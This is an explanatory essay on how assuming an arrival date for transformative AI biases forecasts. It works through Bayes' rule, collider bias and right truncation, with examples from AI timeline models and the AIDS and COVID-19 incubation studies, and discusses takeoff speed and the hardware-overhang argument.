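# Conditioning on When a Transformative Technology Arrives: Selection Effects in Forecasts and Plans

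## What it means to assume an arrival date

A transformative technology is one that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Steam power is the standard past example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main candidate today. Governments, companies and researchers want to know when such a technology will arrive and what the world will look like when it does. They often combine the two questions by picking a date, such as 2030, and describing a world in which the technology exists by then.

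The futures in which the technology exists by 2030 are not a representative sample of all possible futures. In them, research probably went well or the goal was closer than most people thought. If a forecaster assumes the technology arrives by 2030, everything they then say about 2030 applies only to these futures, which is easy to forget a few pages later.

The *arrival date* is the date the technology first meets a stated threshold. Nobody knows it in advance, so a careful forecaster gives a *timeline distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date and to the technology never arriving.

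The chance that the assumed arrival doesn't happen matters when reading published dates. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%, not 50%. By 2065 it was about 60%, so the date with even odds falls between 2050 and 2065.

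*Conditioning* means restricting attention to the worlds (complete ways things might go) in which a stated event happens, and rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using a computer model that generates many possible trajectories of AI progress. From a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, they inferred that AI was making AI progress run at about 1.7 times its historical pace. They then kept only the trajectories that showed that speed-up in November 2026. Few remained, because a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of the model. Among these, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, because the speed-up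 was growing less steeply in the trajectories that met both conditions.

A *selection effect* is a difference between a selected group and the whole that comes from how the group was selected. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that model, mentions a small one in its August 2026 update. METR had measured how much AI speeds up programmers and found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part, which made the volunteers unrepresentative even if their tasks were timed perfectly. Assuming an arrival date likewise selects a group of possible futures that differs from the whole.

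### An example with two kinds of world

Suppose there are only two kinds of world. In fast-progress worlds the research problems are fairly easy, so ordinary effort produces a high rate of improvement. In slow-progress worlds they are hard. A forecaster gives the fast kind a probability of 30% and the slow kind 70%. If progress is fast, the technology has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. If progress is slow, it has a 10% chance. Out of 100 equally likely futures, that gives:

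| | Arrives by 2030 | Does not arrive by 2030 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Slow progress | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Arrival by 2030 has a probability of 25%. Conditioning on it means looking only at the 25 futures in the first column. Eighteen of them are fast, which is 72%. Of the 75 futures in the middle column, 12 are fast, which is 16%. Weighting each percentage by its column's share of all futures gives the original figure: a quarter of 72% plus three quarters of 16% is 30%.

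Early arrival and fast progress tend to occur together, but either can occur without the other. In 12 of the 30 fast futures the technology fails to arrive by 2030, and in 7 of the slow ones it arrives anyway, perhaps because the goal was nearer than it looked. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast quicker gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, than people who expected it later. But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure the remaining distance to human-level AI can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a late arrival. Epoch AI regards this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades off.

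The 72% is the correct probability of fast progress given that the technology arrives by 2030. The forecaster would be wrong to drop that condition and use 72% as the overall probability of fast progress, which is still 30%.

The error can compound. Suppose the forecaster has spent a week writing about 2030, has come to think of fast progress as 72% likely, and then re-estimates the probability of arrival by 2030. The new estimate is 72% of 60% plus 28% of 10%, or 46%, up from 25% without any new evidence. Repeating the mistake raises the probability of fast progress to 94%.

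Lifland and colleagues could let their filtered trajectories influence their actual forecast because they took the speed-up to have already happened. Conditioning on an observed fact, or on a good estimate of one, gives new overall probabilities, whereas conditioning on a supposition gives conditional probabilities and leaves the overall ones unchanged. The 72% figure is conditional on the technology arriving by 2030. If it does arrive by then, 72% will be the right overall figure for someone who has learned only that.

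A forecast that assumes an arrival date can differ from the same person's overall forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists about the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s if that happened, and 2.5% without assuming it would. A headline saying that economists expect AI to bring 3.3% growth would misreport their forecast, because that figure applies only if progress is rapid.

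### Three uses of "suppose it arrives by 2030"

Some people who assume an early arrival date are making a conditional forecast. They want to know what else is probably true if the technology arrives early. This is the evidential reading, because it treats early arrival as evidence about the rest of the world. People can ask this without thinking an early arrival is likely. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the AI company's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true, but still works through what the preceding months would have to look like if it did.

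Other people want to know what would change if somebody made the technology arrive sooner, for example by subsidising it or lifting a restriction. This is the causal reading, and a conditional probability does not settle it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on a proposal to let betting markets choose policies, notes that a 90% chance of A given B describes what to expect on observing B, but leaves open what would follow from bringing B about. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight gives the example of a market that would surely rate the blog's readers as more charming and good-looking than other people, not because reading it makes them so, but because some other trait lies behind both.

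A forecaster with a simulation can answer the evidential question by running it many times and discarding the runs in which the technology comes late. To answer the causal question, the forecaster changes a setting, runs the simulation again and keeps all the runs. The AI Futures Project has also used its model to answer causal questions. It added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training runs, partly to predict the effects of policies that cut the computing power available for AI development.

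Planners may assume a 2030 arrival even while thinking it improbable, because that is where their plans matter most. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability of an arrival date from its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if that date turned out to be right. A planning assumption can rest entirely on leverage. Making one is a decision about where to direct effort, and it gives the planner no new information about the world.

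The three uses can lead to three different answers to the same question, such as which of the two kinds of world described earlier to have in mind when supposing arrival by 2030.

A forecaster should mostly picture fast progress, at 72%.

Suppose a minister now proposes a crash programme large enough to deliver the technology by 2030 whether the research problems are easy or hard. The programme would pay for more research but wouldn't make the problems any easier. If it goes ahead and the technology arrives by 2030, the probability that the problems were easy is still 30%. The arrival is no longer evidence that they were easy, because it would have happened either way.

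Suppose an official is drafting emergency rules for an arrival by 2030, because a later arrival would leave time to draft better ones. If progress is fast, any such rules would be obsolete within weeks, but if it is slow, they would hold for years. The official should then write for slow progress, even though it accounts for only 28% of the early arrivals, because the rules do no good in the rest. The chance that anyone will need the rules by 2030 is still 25%, since drafting them doesn't make an early arrival more likely.

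Real questions are often a blend, as in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Subtracting its 2.5% from its 3.3% does not give the effect of rapid AI progress on growth, because the 2.5% already includes the chance that the economists gave to rapid progress, and some of the gap may come from whatever made progress rapid, such as an economy strong enough to pay for it.

### Why the threshold comes first

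This arithmetic requires a definition of "arrival", and the definitions in use differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Lifland and colleagues date the "superhuman AI researcher" to roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Forethought uses the full automation of AI research and development. The "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues also requires robots that can help in any home or factory. AI could meet the research thresholds in 2027 and still not meet the robotics or price requirements in 2030.

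Even with the same date, a looser definition of arrival includes more worlds and changes the mix of fast- and slow-progress worlds among them. With the example's 30% chance of fast progress and 70% chance of slow progress, arrival could mean something much easier, such as an AI that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, which is part of the "slow" scenario in the economists' survey. If this has a 95% chance of happening by 2030 in fast-progress worlds and an 80% chance in slow ones, arrival is about 85% likely, and given arrival the chance of fast progress is 34%, barely above the original 30%. Under a definition so strict that fast-progress worlds meet it 20% of the time and slow ones 1% of the time, arrival by 2030 raises the chance of fast progress to about 90%.

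Arguments go wrong when the meaning of "arrival" changes partway through. Someone might say that arrival by 2030 is 85% likely, thinking of the programming assistant, and then add that arrival by 2030 would mean a 72% chance of fast progress, which is true only for the original, stricter threshold. Multiplying the two figures makes the probability of fast progress seem to be at least 61%, although in the example it is never more than 30%.

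A stated threshold doesn't fully define an arrival date, because forecasters also make assumptions about the development leading up to it. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had not been clear about these assumptions. Its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns from non-technical causes such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

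Lifland and colleagues write in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, while the experts surveyed that spring give a median of 2050 for AGI. Part of the 23-year gap exists because the two groups forecast different things, under different assumptions and half a year apart. Lifland and colleagues forecast the automation of research, assuming that nobody deliberately slows it down much. The surveyed experts forecast something that can do nearly every desk job at a tolerable price, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

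## How to calculate what an early arrival implies

In the two-world example, fast progress went from 30% likely to 72% likely once the forecaster assumed arrival by 2030. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the same answer without a table and works for any number of worlds. Write g for the rate of progress and T for the time until arrival. Then:

P(g | T ≤ t) = P(g) × P(T ≤ t | g) / P(T ≤ t)

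The vertical bar means "given". The last two terms compare the chance of arrival by time t at that rate of progress with the chance overall. The chance of arrival by 2030 was 60% with fast progress and 25% overall, which is a ratio of 2.4. Multiplying the initial 30% chance of fast progress by 2.4 gives a 72% chance of fast progress given arrival by 2030. If the forecaster assumes an exact date, T = t replaces T ≤ t throughout.

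The 60% was simply part of the example. To work out such a number, a forecaster has to say how far away the technology is. The simplest way is to treat progress as a journey at constant speed:

T = D / g

D is the remaining distance to the threshold, in the units that g measures per year. The technology can arrive early because g is high or because D is small, and Bayes' rule applies to both in the same way.

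### Four worlds

Suppose D is either 4 or 8 units and g is either 0.5 or 1 unit a year, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Distance D | Rate g | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16 |

If the forecaster assumes arrival within 4 years, only the first world is left, so progress is certainly fast and the goal near. If the forecaster assumes arrival within 8 years, three worlds are left. Two of them have fast progress and two have a near goal, so the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 67%, as does the probability of a near goal. If the forecaster assumes arrival at exactly 8 years, two worlds are left, one with slow progress toward a near goal and one with fast progress toward a distant goal. The probability of fast progress is then 50%, the same as before any assumption about arrival.

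People who talk about "a 2034 scenario" rarely say whether they mean arrival by 2034 or arrival in 2034. In this example, with 2026 as the starting year, conditioning on arrival by 2034 would raise the probability of fast progress, while conditioning on arrival in 2034 would leave it unchanged.

The assumption also links D and g, which were independent at the start. Before it was made, learning that progress was slow would have left the odds on the distance even. In the three worlds where the technology arrives within 8 years, slow progress means that the distance must be short, because covering the long distance slowly takes 16 years. If the technology arrives at exactly 8 years, knowing either quantity is enough to work out the other.

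| Assumption | Chance of fast progress | Chance goal is near, if progress is fast | Chance goal is near, if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Within 8 years | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| At exactly 8 years | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Statisticians call this *collider bias*, because in a diagram of causes the arrows from D and g collide at T. It is also called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. If two unrelated diseases can each put someone in hospital, a patient who doesn't have the first must be there for some other reason, and so is more likely than someone outside the hospital to have the second. Anyone who studied only hospital patients would think that each disease protected people from the other.

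Slow progress is evidence that the goal is close only if we have already assumed an early arrival, and it doesn't make the goal any closer.

Only one of the three worlds in which the technology arrives within 8 years has both fast progress and a near goal. A scenario writer who has picked an early date can easily miss this and assume both, since each helps to explain the date. But if the writer has already assumed fast progress, the early date gives no further reason in this example to think the goal is near.

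### How much of an early arrival is due to speed

Real forecasters spread their probabilities over a continuous range. A convenient choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, so that twice the median is as likely as half of it. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln T = ln D − ln g

If D and g are independent, the variance of ln T is the sum of the other two variances. When the technology arrives earlier than the median date, the shortfall in ln T splits between speed and distance in proportion to those variances. Speed's share is:

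var(ln g) / (var(ln g) + var(ln D))

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for ln g and 0.6 for ln D. The variances are 0.09 and 0.36, so speed's share is 0.09/0.45, or 20%. If the technology arrives in half the median time, the factor of 2 splits into 2^0.2 for speed and 2^0.8 for distance. The median g is therefore about 15% higher than before, and the median D is about 43% smaller.

In this example, the goal was near in most of the worlds with an early arrival. Given an early arrival, there is a 98% probability that D is below its original median, but only about a 70% probability that g is above its own. A forecaster who pictures a frantic pace of research because the date is early has mostly misread what that date implies.

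Assuming arrival *by* half the median time, rather than at it, includes even earlier dates, so the shifts are larger. A typical g is about 23% higher and a typical D about 57% smaller, but speed's share is still 20%.

### Speed and distance in AI forecasts

The share can also come out the other way. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. They have since replaced the forecast, but it gives ranges for both speed and distance. They measured progress by METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In early 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from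 one month to 1,200 years. Both forecasters expected the horizon to double every 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

If the horizon grows by doubling, the distance is the number of doublings still to go. Lifland's interval runs from a month to 1,200 years, a ratio of more than 14,000. At 2,000 working hours to the year, that is about 9 to 23 doublings, with 16 in the middle. The top of that range is 2.5 times the bottom, while the longest doubling time is 3.6 times the shortest, so the distance is proportionally less uncertain than the doubling time.

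The standard deviations of the logarithms are roughly 0.50 for speed and 0.35 for distance, so speed's share is about two thirds. Jurkovic's intervals give almost the same share, about 70%, even though Jurkovic thought a horizon of only 1.5 months would be enough. On Lifland's figures, arrival in half the median time would typically mean 13 doublings at 2.8 months each instead of 16 at 4.5 months.

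That calculation uses a constant doubling time and leaves out the rest of the model, such as AI's contribution to AI research. Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, 9 doublings would then take about 28 months and 23 would take about 41. Because the later doublings are so short, the extra 14 add only about 13 months, so distance matters little and speed's share rises to more than 90%.

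A later model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters. Two of them affect the date much more than the others, and both are very uncertain. One affects the speed of progress, through how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. The other is the distance to cover, meaning how much more capable AI has to become to automate a given share of research. To go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%, AI might need anything from a 4.5-fold to a 67-fold gain in efficiency.

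Dividing distance by speed comes fairly close to the model's result. In the model, at the start of 2026, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows 5-fold, a combined 13-fold. With the other inputs at the middle of their ranges, automating 99% of AI research takes a gain of about two million-fold. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. The full simulation, in which automation speeds up research while growth in computing power eventually slows, has a median of 2032. In the simple division, moving only the second parameter across its range shifts the date from the start of 2029 to the spring of 2034.

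METR concludes that an arrival after 2036 would require both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The latest arrival in the four-world example also required both a slow rate and a long distance.

### When speed and distance are already linked

The variance share assumes that D and g are independent before anyone assumes a date. If they aren't, the covariance of ln g and ln D comes off the top of the fraction once and off the bottom twice:

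(var(ln g) − cov) / (var(ln g) + var(ln D) − 2 cov)

With the same standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6, speed's share rises from 20% to 29% if fast progress tends to go with a near goal, with a correlation of −0.5. The share falls to zero if the correlation is +0.5, meaning that fast progress tends to go with a distant goal. An early arrival would then be no evidence of fast progress, and with a higher correlation it would be evidence of slow progress.

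A positive correlation can be reasonable. Anyone who thinks AI improves quickly on benchmarks because the benchmarks test the easy part of the job will expect quick gains to go together with a lot of work left to do.

The AI Futures Project encountered a version of this problem in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). By default, its model assumes that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. When this was changed to exponential growth and one forecaster's other settings were kept, the median date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. The forecaster doubted that the other settings should stay fixed, because a different growth curve also changes what a given horizon means, and therefore how long a horizon full automation requires. If the forecaster is right, changing g also changes D.

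Forecasters who filter simulation runs by arrival date don't need the formula, because their simulation can include any correlations they believe exist.

### Right truncation in epidemics

Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem since the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s. They want to estimate the time between two events in the course of a disease, such as infection and the first symptoms. Early in an epidemic, they often have data only on people who have already had the second event. This is called *right truncation*, and it makes these intervals look too short.

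Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, analysed a sample of 304 people who had died of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom by 5 April 2020. The sample includes people who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within five days, so it misses anyone who fell ill that day and died three weeks later. The average time from symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days. When Seaman and colleagues allowed for the missing people, one family of curves gave averages from 19 to 36 days, depending on the method of fitting.

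AIDS took years to develop after HIV infection. Researchers studied people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions, because the date of the transfusion gave the date of infection. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses the American data, which cover only patients diagnosed with AIDS between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in 1980 could be included only if they fell ill within about six years.

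Early estimates of the average incubation period varied widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, cited one recent analysis that put it at 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, and a rougher one that put it at 15. Their own estimate was 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989), which had plentiful information on when the city's gay men had caught HIV, gave a median of 9.8 years. The groups and methods differ, so truncation can't explain the whole gap between 4.5 and 9.8. But few people with a ten-year incubation could have appeared in data that stopped in 1986.

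COVID-19 has a much shorter incubation period, so researchers could soon compare early estimates with fuller data. Zhao, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *BETS*, studied people who caught the virus in Wuhan and left before the travel ban of 23 January 2020. The cases that health agencies had confirmed by 31 January gave a median incubation period of 3.5 days, with 95% of people showing symptoms within 9.5 days. The full data gave 4.6 and 13.5 days. About 30% of the cases were confirmed only after 31 January, at least eight days after those people were infected.

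The error was largest for the people slowest to show symptoms, who matter most for setting the length of a quarantine. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) used 65 cases from before 20 January. Correcting for truncation raised the average incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days and the estimated share of people who take more than 14 days to show symptoms from 0.06% to 0.75%, about twelve times as many.

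The correction compares each person only with people the researchers could have observed. If someone caught the virus six days before the cut-off and showed symptoms after two, the analyst divides the probability of a two-day delay by the probability of any delay up to six days. The analyst does this for everyone and looks for the distribution of delays that best fits the results. When Zhao and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to the data available on 31 January, they got a median of 4.8 days and a 95th percentile of 14.4 days, close to the figures from the full data. The corrected estimate was less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the median from 3.0 to 6.0 days.

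A growing epidemic makes the problem worse, because most infections are recent. In *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases* (2024), Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues compare this to a growing population, which has more young people than its death rates alone would produce. If infections grow exponentially at a rate r, a delay of τ days is underrepresented by a factor of exp(−rτ). With the growth rate of 0.30 a day and the average incubation of 5.6 days that Zhao and colleagues fitted, people developing symptoms on a given day would have had an average incubation of only about 3 days. Park and colleagues advise analysts to correct for growth or for truncation, but usually not both, because in a growing epidemic the two corrections remove essentially the same bias.

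Growth can also bias estimates in the opposite direction. Investigators often know only that a traveller caught the virus sometime during a long stay in Wuhan. If they treat every day of the stay as equally likely, they place the infection too early, because the virus was far more common by the end. In Zhao and colleagues' full data, this mistake alone raised the median to 9.2 days. Several influential early studies made both mistakes, which by chance nearly cancelled out.

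No correction can show how many delays are longer than the longest one researchers could have observed. Seaman and colleagues fitted two families of curves to the British deaths, and the two looked much alike over the first 31 days. Their estimates of the share of deaths that occurred after more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the raw sample.

### Possible worlds are not patients

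A forecaster who assumes arrival by 2030 keeps the worlds with short waits and drops those with long ones, much as an early sample of patients does. The remaining worlds aren't typical of all worlds, just as those patients aren't typical of everyone who catches the disease.

The resemblance ends there. Epidemiologists want to know about the whole population but have data on only part of it. The forecaster starts with a distribution over all the worlds and deliberately leaves some out, so undoing the selection only requires going back to the original distribution.

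Researchers can also count patients, whereas the proportions of fast and slow worlds come from the forecaster's own judgement. If 30% was a poor estimate of the chance of fast progress, the conditional estimate from Bayes' rule will be poor too, and there will be no later worlds to reveal the error the way the February cases did in 2020.

The correction for growth has no counterpart in forecasting either. While an epidemic grows, more patients catch the disease each day, so short waits are over-represented among the cases seen so far. All the possible worlds in a forecast start from the same present, so a forecaster has no such bias to correct by marking down early arrivals.

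Right truncation can arise when forecasters use historical data. If they measure how long past technologies took to get from first prototype to wide use, but count only those now in wide use, the average will be too short because it leaves out slow technologies that are still on their way. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns against confusing truncation with right censoring, in which researchers know about a case but haven't yet seen how it ends. A historian of technology can often turn truncation into censoring by listing the unfinished projects too. If a prototype from 1990 is still not in wide use in 2026, its wait is at least 36 years, and researchers can use that minimum in standard methods.

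## Whether an early arrival means faster change afterwards

So far, "fast progress" has meant fast progress up to the arrival date. Someone planning for an arrival in 2030 also needs to know how quickly AI will improve after that, because a government with ten years to respond to human-level AI can do far more than one with ten weeks. Many forecasters think an early arrival would probably lead to rapid change, but others have argued that an early arrival is the best way to avoid rapid change.

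*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from substantially useful to far beyond human ability. Sources define its start and end differently. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the classic definition as the time from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means profitably and with less than a year's work.

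These choices affect the forecasts. Davidson gave a 50% chance of a takeoff shorter than three years when counting tasks across the whole economy, but only 30% when counting tasks in AI research. The estimates differ because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research first, so research would already be speeding up by the time AI could do a fifth of everyone else's work. Forecasts also depend on whether they measure what AI can do or what people use it for. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. If AI did what its developers intended, Davidson expected its use to take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and caution about handing over decisions.

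To find out whether early arrival and fast takeoff go together, a forecaster also has to condition on when takeoff starts, not when it ends. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2032, and takeoff from AGI to superintelligence is equally likely to last one year or five, whichever date is right. If we assume AGI by 2028, a one-year takeoff is still 50% likely. If we assume superintelligence by 2030, a one-year takeoff is certain, because only AGI in 2028 followed by a one-year takeoff meets that deadline. This is true even though early AGI doesn't speed up takeoff in this example.

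### Why the two might go together

Easy research problems could cause both an early arrival of AGI and fast progress afterwards, because each improvement in AI would be cheap and quick to find. Forethought makes the converse point that if improvements are difficult, expensive or slow, AGI comes later and takeoff takes longer.

Forethought also considers the order in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. AI can write better AI software, design better chips or help to produce more chips, and each of these leads to better AI. A company can try out new software in days or weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster of these feedback loops first, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software, and a late one would depend more on making chips. Forethought expects progress after AI research is fully automated to be slower if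 that happens in 2035 than if it happens in 2027, and slower still if it happens in 2045.

Davidson's 2023 model gives an idea of how strong the link could be. It measures the difficulty of AGI by the computing power needed to train it with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations. Lowering the median to 10³¹ makes a short takeoff much more likely:

| Median computing power needed for AGI | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
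|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks is part of the total distance to AGI, so if AGI is close, that gap can't be large. Davidson's best guess was that closing it would take a 10,000-fold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Effective compute would probably grow more than 5-fold a year during takeoff, and could grow 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at 5-fold a year and two years at 100-fold. Davidson also thought the gap might be much smaller, because human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and training an AI model three times bigger takes about ten times the computing power. A 10-fold increase would take about 17 months at the slower rate.

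With Davidson's settings, this model predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that with newer data, the same model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The model's logic doesn't depend on those dates. An early arrival can come from a short distance or a high speed. Both also shorten the last stretch if the speed lasts, but it might not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, noted in December 2025 that AI had been improving unusually fast since 2024. A plausible explanation was that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They couldn't keep expanding it at that pace once it took up most of their training budget. If a temporary boost like this brings AGI forward, the early arrival is weak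 evidence about the pace of change afterwards.

Forecasters' opinions may not show a link between early arrival and faster change, even if the link is real. According to Planned Obsolescence, people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder kind of AGI. They then appear to expect a long takeoff because they measure it from an easier milestone. Planned Obsolescence's own view is that a later start probably goes with a slower takeoff.

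### The hardware overhang

OpenAI argued the opposite in February 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. He thought an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay from later in 2023, quotes the statement and tries to make the best case for it. Its two authors had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept the argument.

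A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing power that a new method could use at once. If chips are scarce when AGI arrives, its developers must wait for more before they can run many more copies or train a much larger successor. If AGI instead arrives after another fifteen years of filling data centres, the new method could spread across all that hardware within weeks, and progress would suddenly speed up.

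The essay lists several things that could make the overhang larger later, including better chip technology, a sudden flood of investment, and a moratorium on large training runs, during which manufacturers would keep making chips. It also argues that AI companies could coordinate more easily in 2023 than later, because there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western, and most acknowledged the risks. Coordination would let companies agree to go through takeoff slowly.

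By this argument, a leading company might make takeoff safer by using up spare computing power now, even though that brings AGI closer. The world would lose time before takeoff but gain time during it, when researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and regulators could observe the systems they were regulating. One commenter guessed that a pause would add about six months before takeoff and remove three months during it. By that estimate, hurrying is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

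Another commenter replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company has much more influence over the arrival date, and if the technology allows a fast takeoff, hurrying just leaves less time to prepare. A third thought that governments could slow hardware down too. Chips come from a fragile supply chain that crosses several countries, so a few of those countries could stop an overhang from building up.

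People also disagree about what "overhang" means. Some use it for the gap between the computing power that developers are using and what they could use if they spent as much as possible. An early AGI would come with a larger overhang in that sense, because spending could still grow. Altman probably meant the extra computing power that comes from chips improving every year. An AGI that would need an enormous data centre today might run on a small cluster if researchers first built it ten years from now. Others mean how much more efficient AGI's algorithms could become, once it exists, on the hardware that developers used to build it. Early arrival means a smaller overhang in these last two senses.

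A late arrival can happen in two ways. Researchers might work for ten years and then succeed, or they might stop for ten years, restart and succeed almost at once. If they stopped, chips kept improving and piling up with no frontier research to use them. If they kept working, developers used each new generation of chips as it came out, so there is a large unused stock only if the last missing piece was a single big insight that suddenly put all that hardware to better use.

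OpenAI's argument is strongest as a warning that deliberately stopping research while chip production continues could cause a faster takeoff later. It doesn't show that AGI is likely to take off faster if it arrives late simply because it was hard to build. A forecaster who assumes a late date without assuming a pause is mostly considering worlds where AGI was hard to build.

### Gradual takeoff as a cause and as evidence

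Takeoff speed can also affect the arrival date. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* suggests calling takeoffs "gradual" or "sudden" instead of "slow" or "fast", because people confuse a slow takeoff with a late one. It uses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and sudden otherwise. On this definition, much of a gradual takeoff happens before AGI arrives.

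Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, used to think that a gradual takeoff implied an earlier AGI. If takeoff is gradual, AI becomes valuable well before it reaches human level. It earns money, attracts investment and helps with research, all of which makes AGI arrive sooner. If takeoff is sudden, AI is of little use until shortly before AGI, so it can't speed up progress much.

Shlegeris then noticed that takeoff speed also changes what we can infer from the abilities of present-day AI. If takeoff is gradual, impressive AI should appear years before AGI, so if AI still can't match a bee or earn a trillion dollars a year, AGI must be some way off. If takeoff is sudden, AI could look just as weak shortly before AGI. Someone who sees weak AI and then learns that takeoff will be gradual should therefore expect AGI later. Shlegeris concluded that gradual takeoff causes AGI to arrive earlier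 but is evidence that it will arrive later, and that on balance the evidence mattered more.

People who believe in gradual takeoff could once infer that AGI was far off because AI was still weak. That inference no longer holds, because AI is now noticeably speeding up AI research. The gradual takeoff may already be well under way.

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* defends the causal half of Shlegeris's point. Reaching AGI takes a certain amount of research progress, so if useful AI speeds up research along the way, AGI arrives sooner. In Davidson's 2023 model, with the difficulty of AGI held constant, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years.

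The phrase "with the difficulty held constant" is essential because people disagree about how hard AGI is. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff next week and someone who expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200 can both hold consistent views if they differ on that difficulty. An earlier version of the post said "all else being equal", but the author agreed to change it after a commenter pointed out that gradual and sudden takeoffs differ in so many ways that it isn't clear what "all else" would be.

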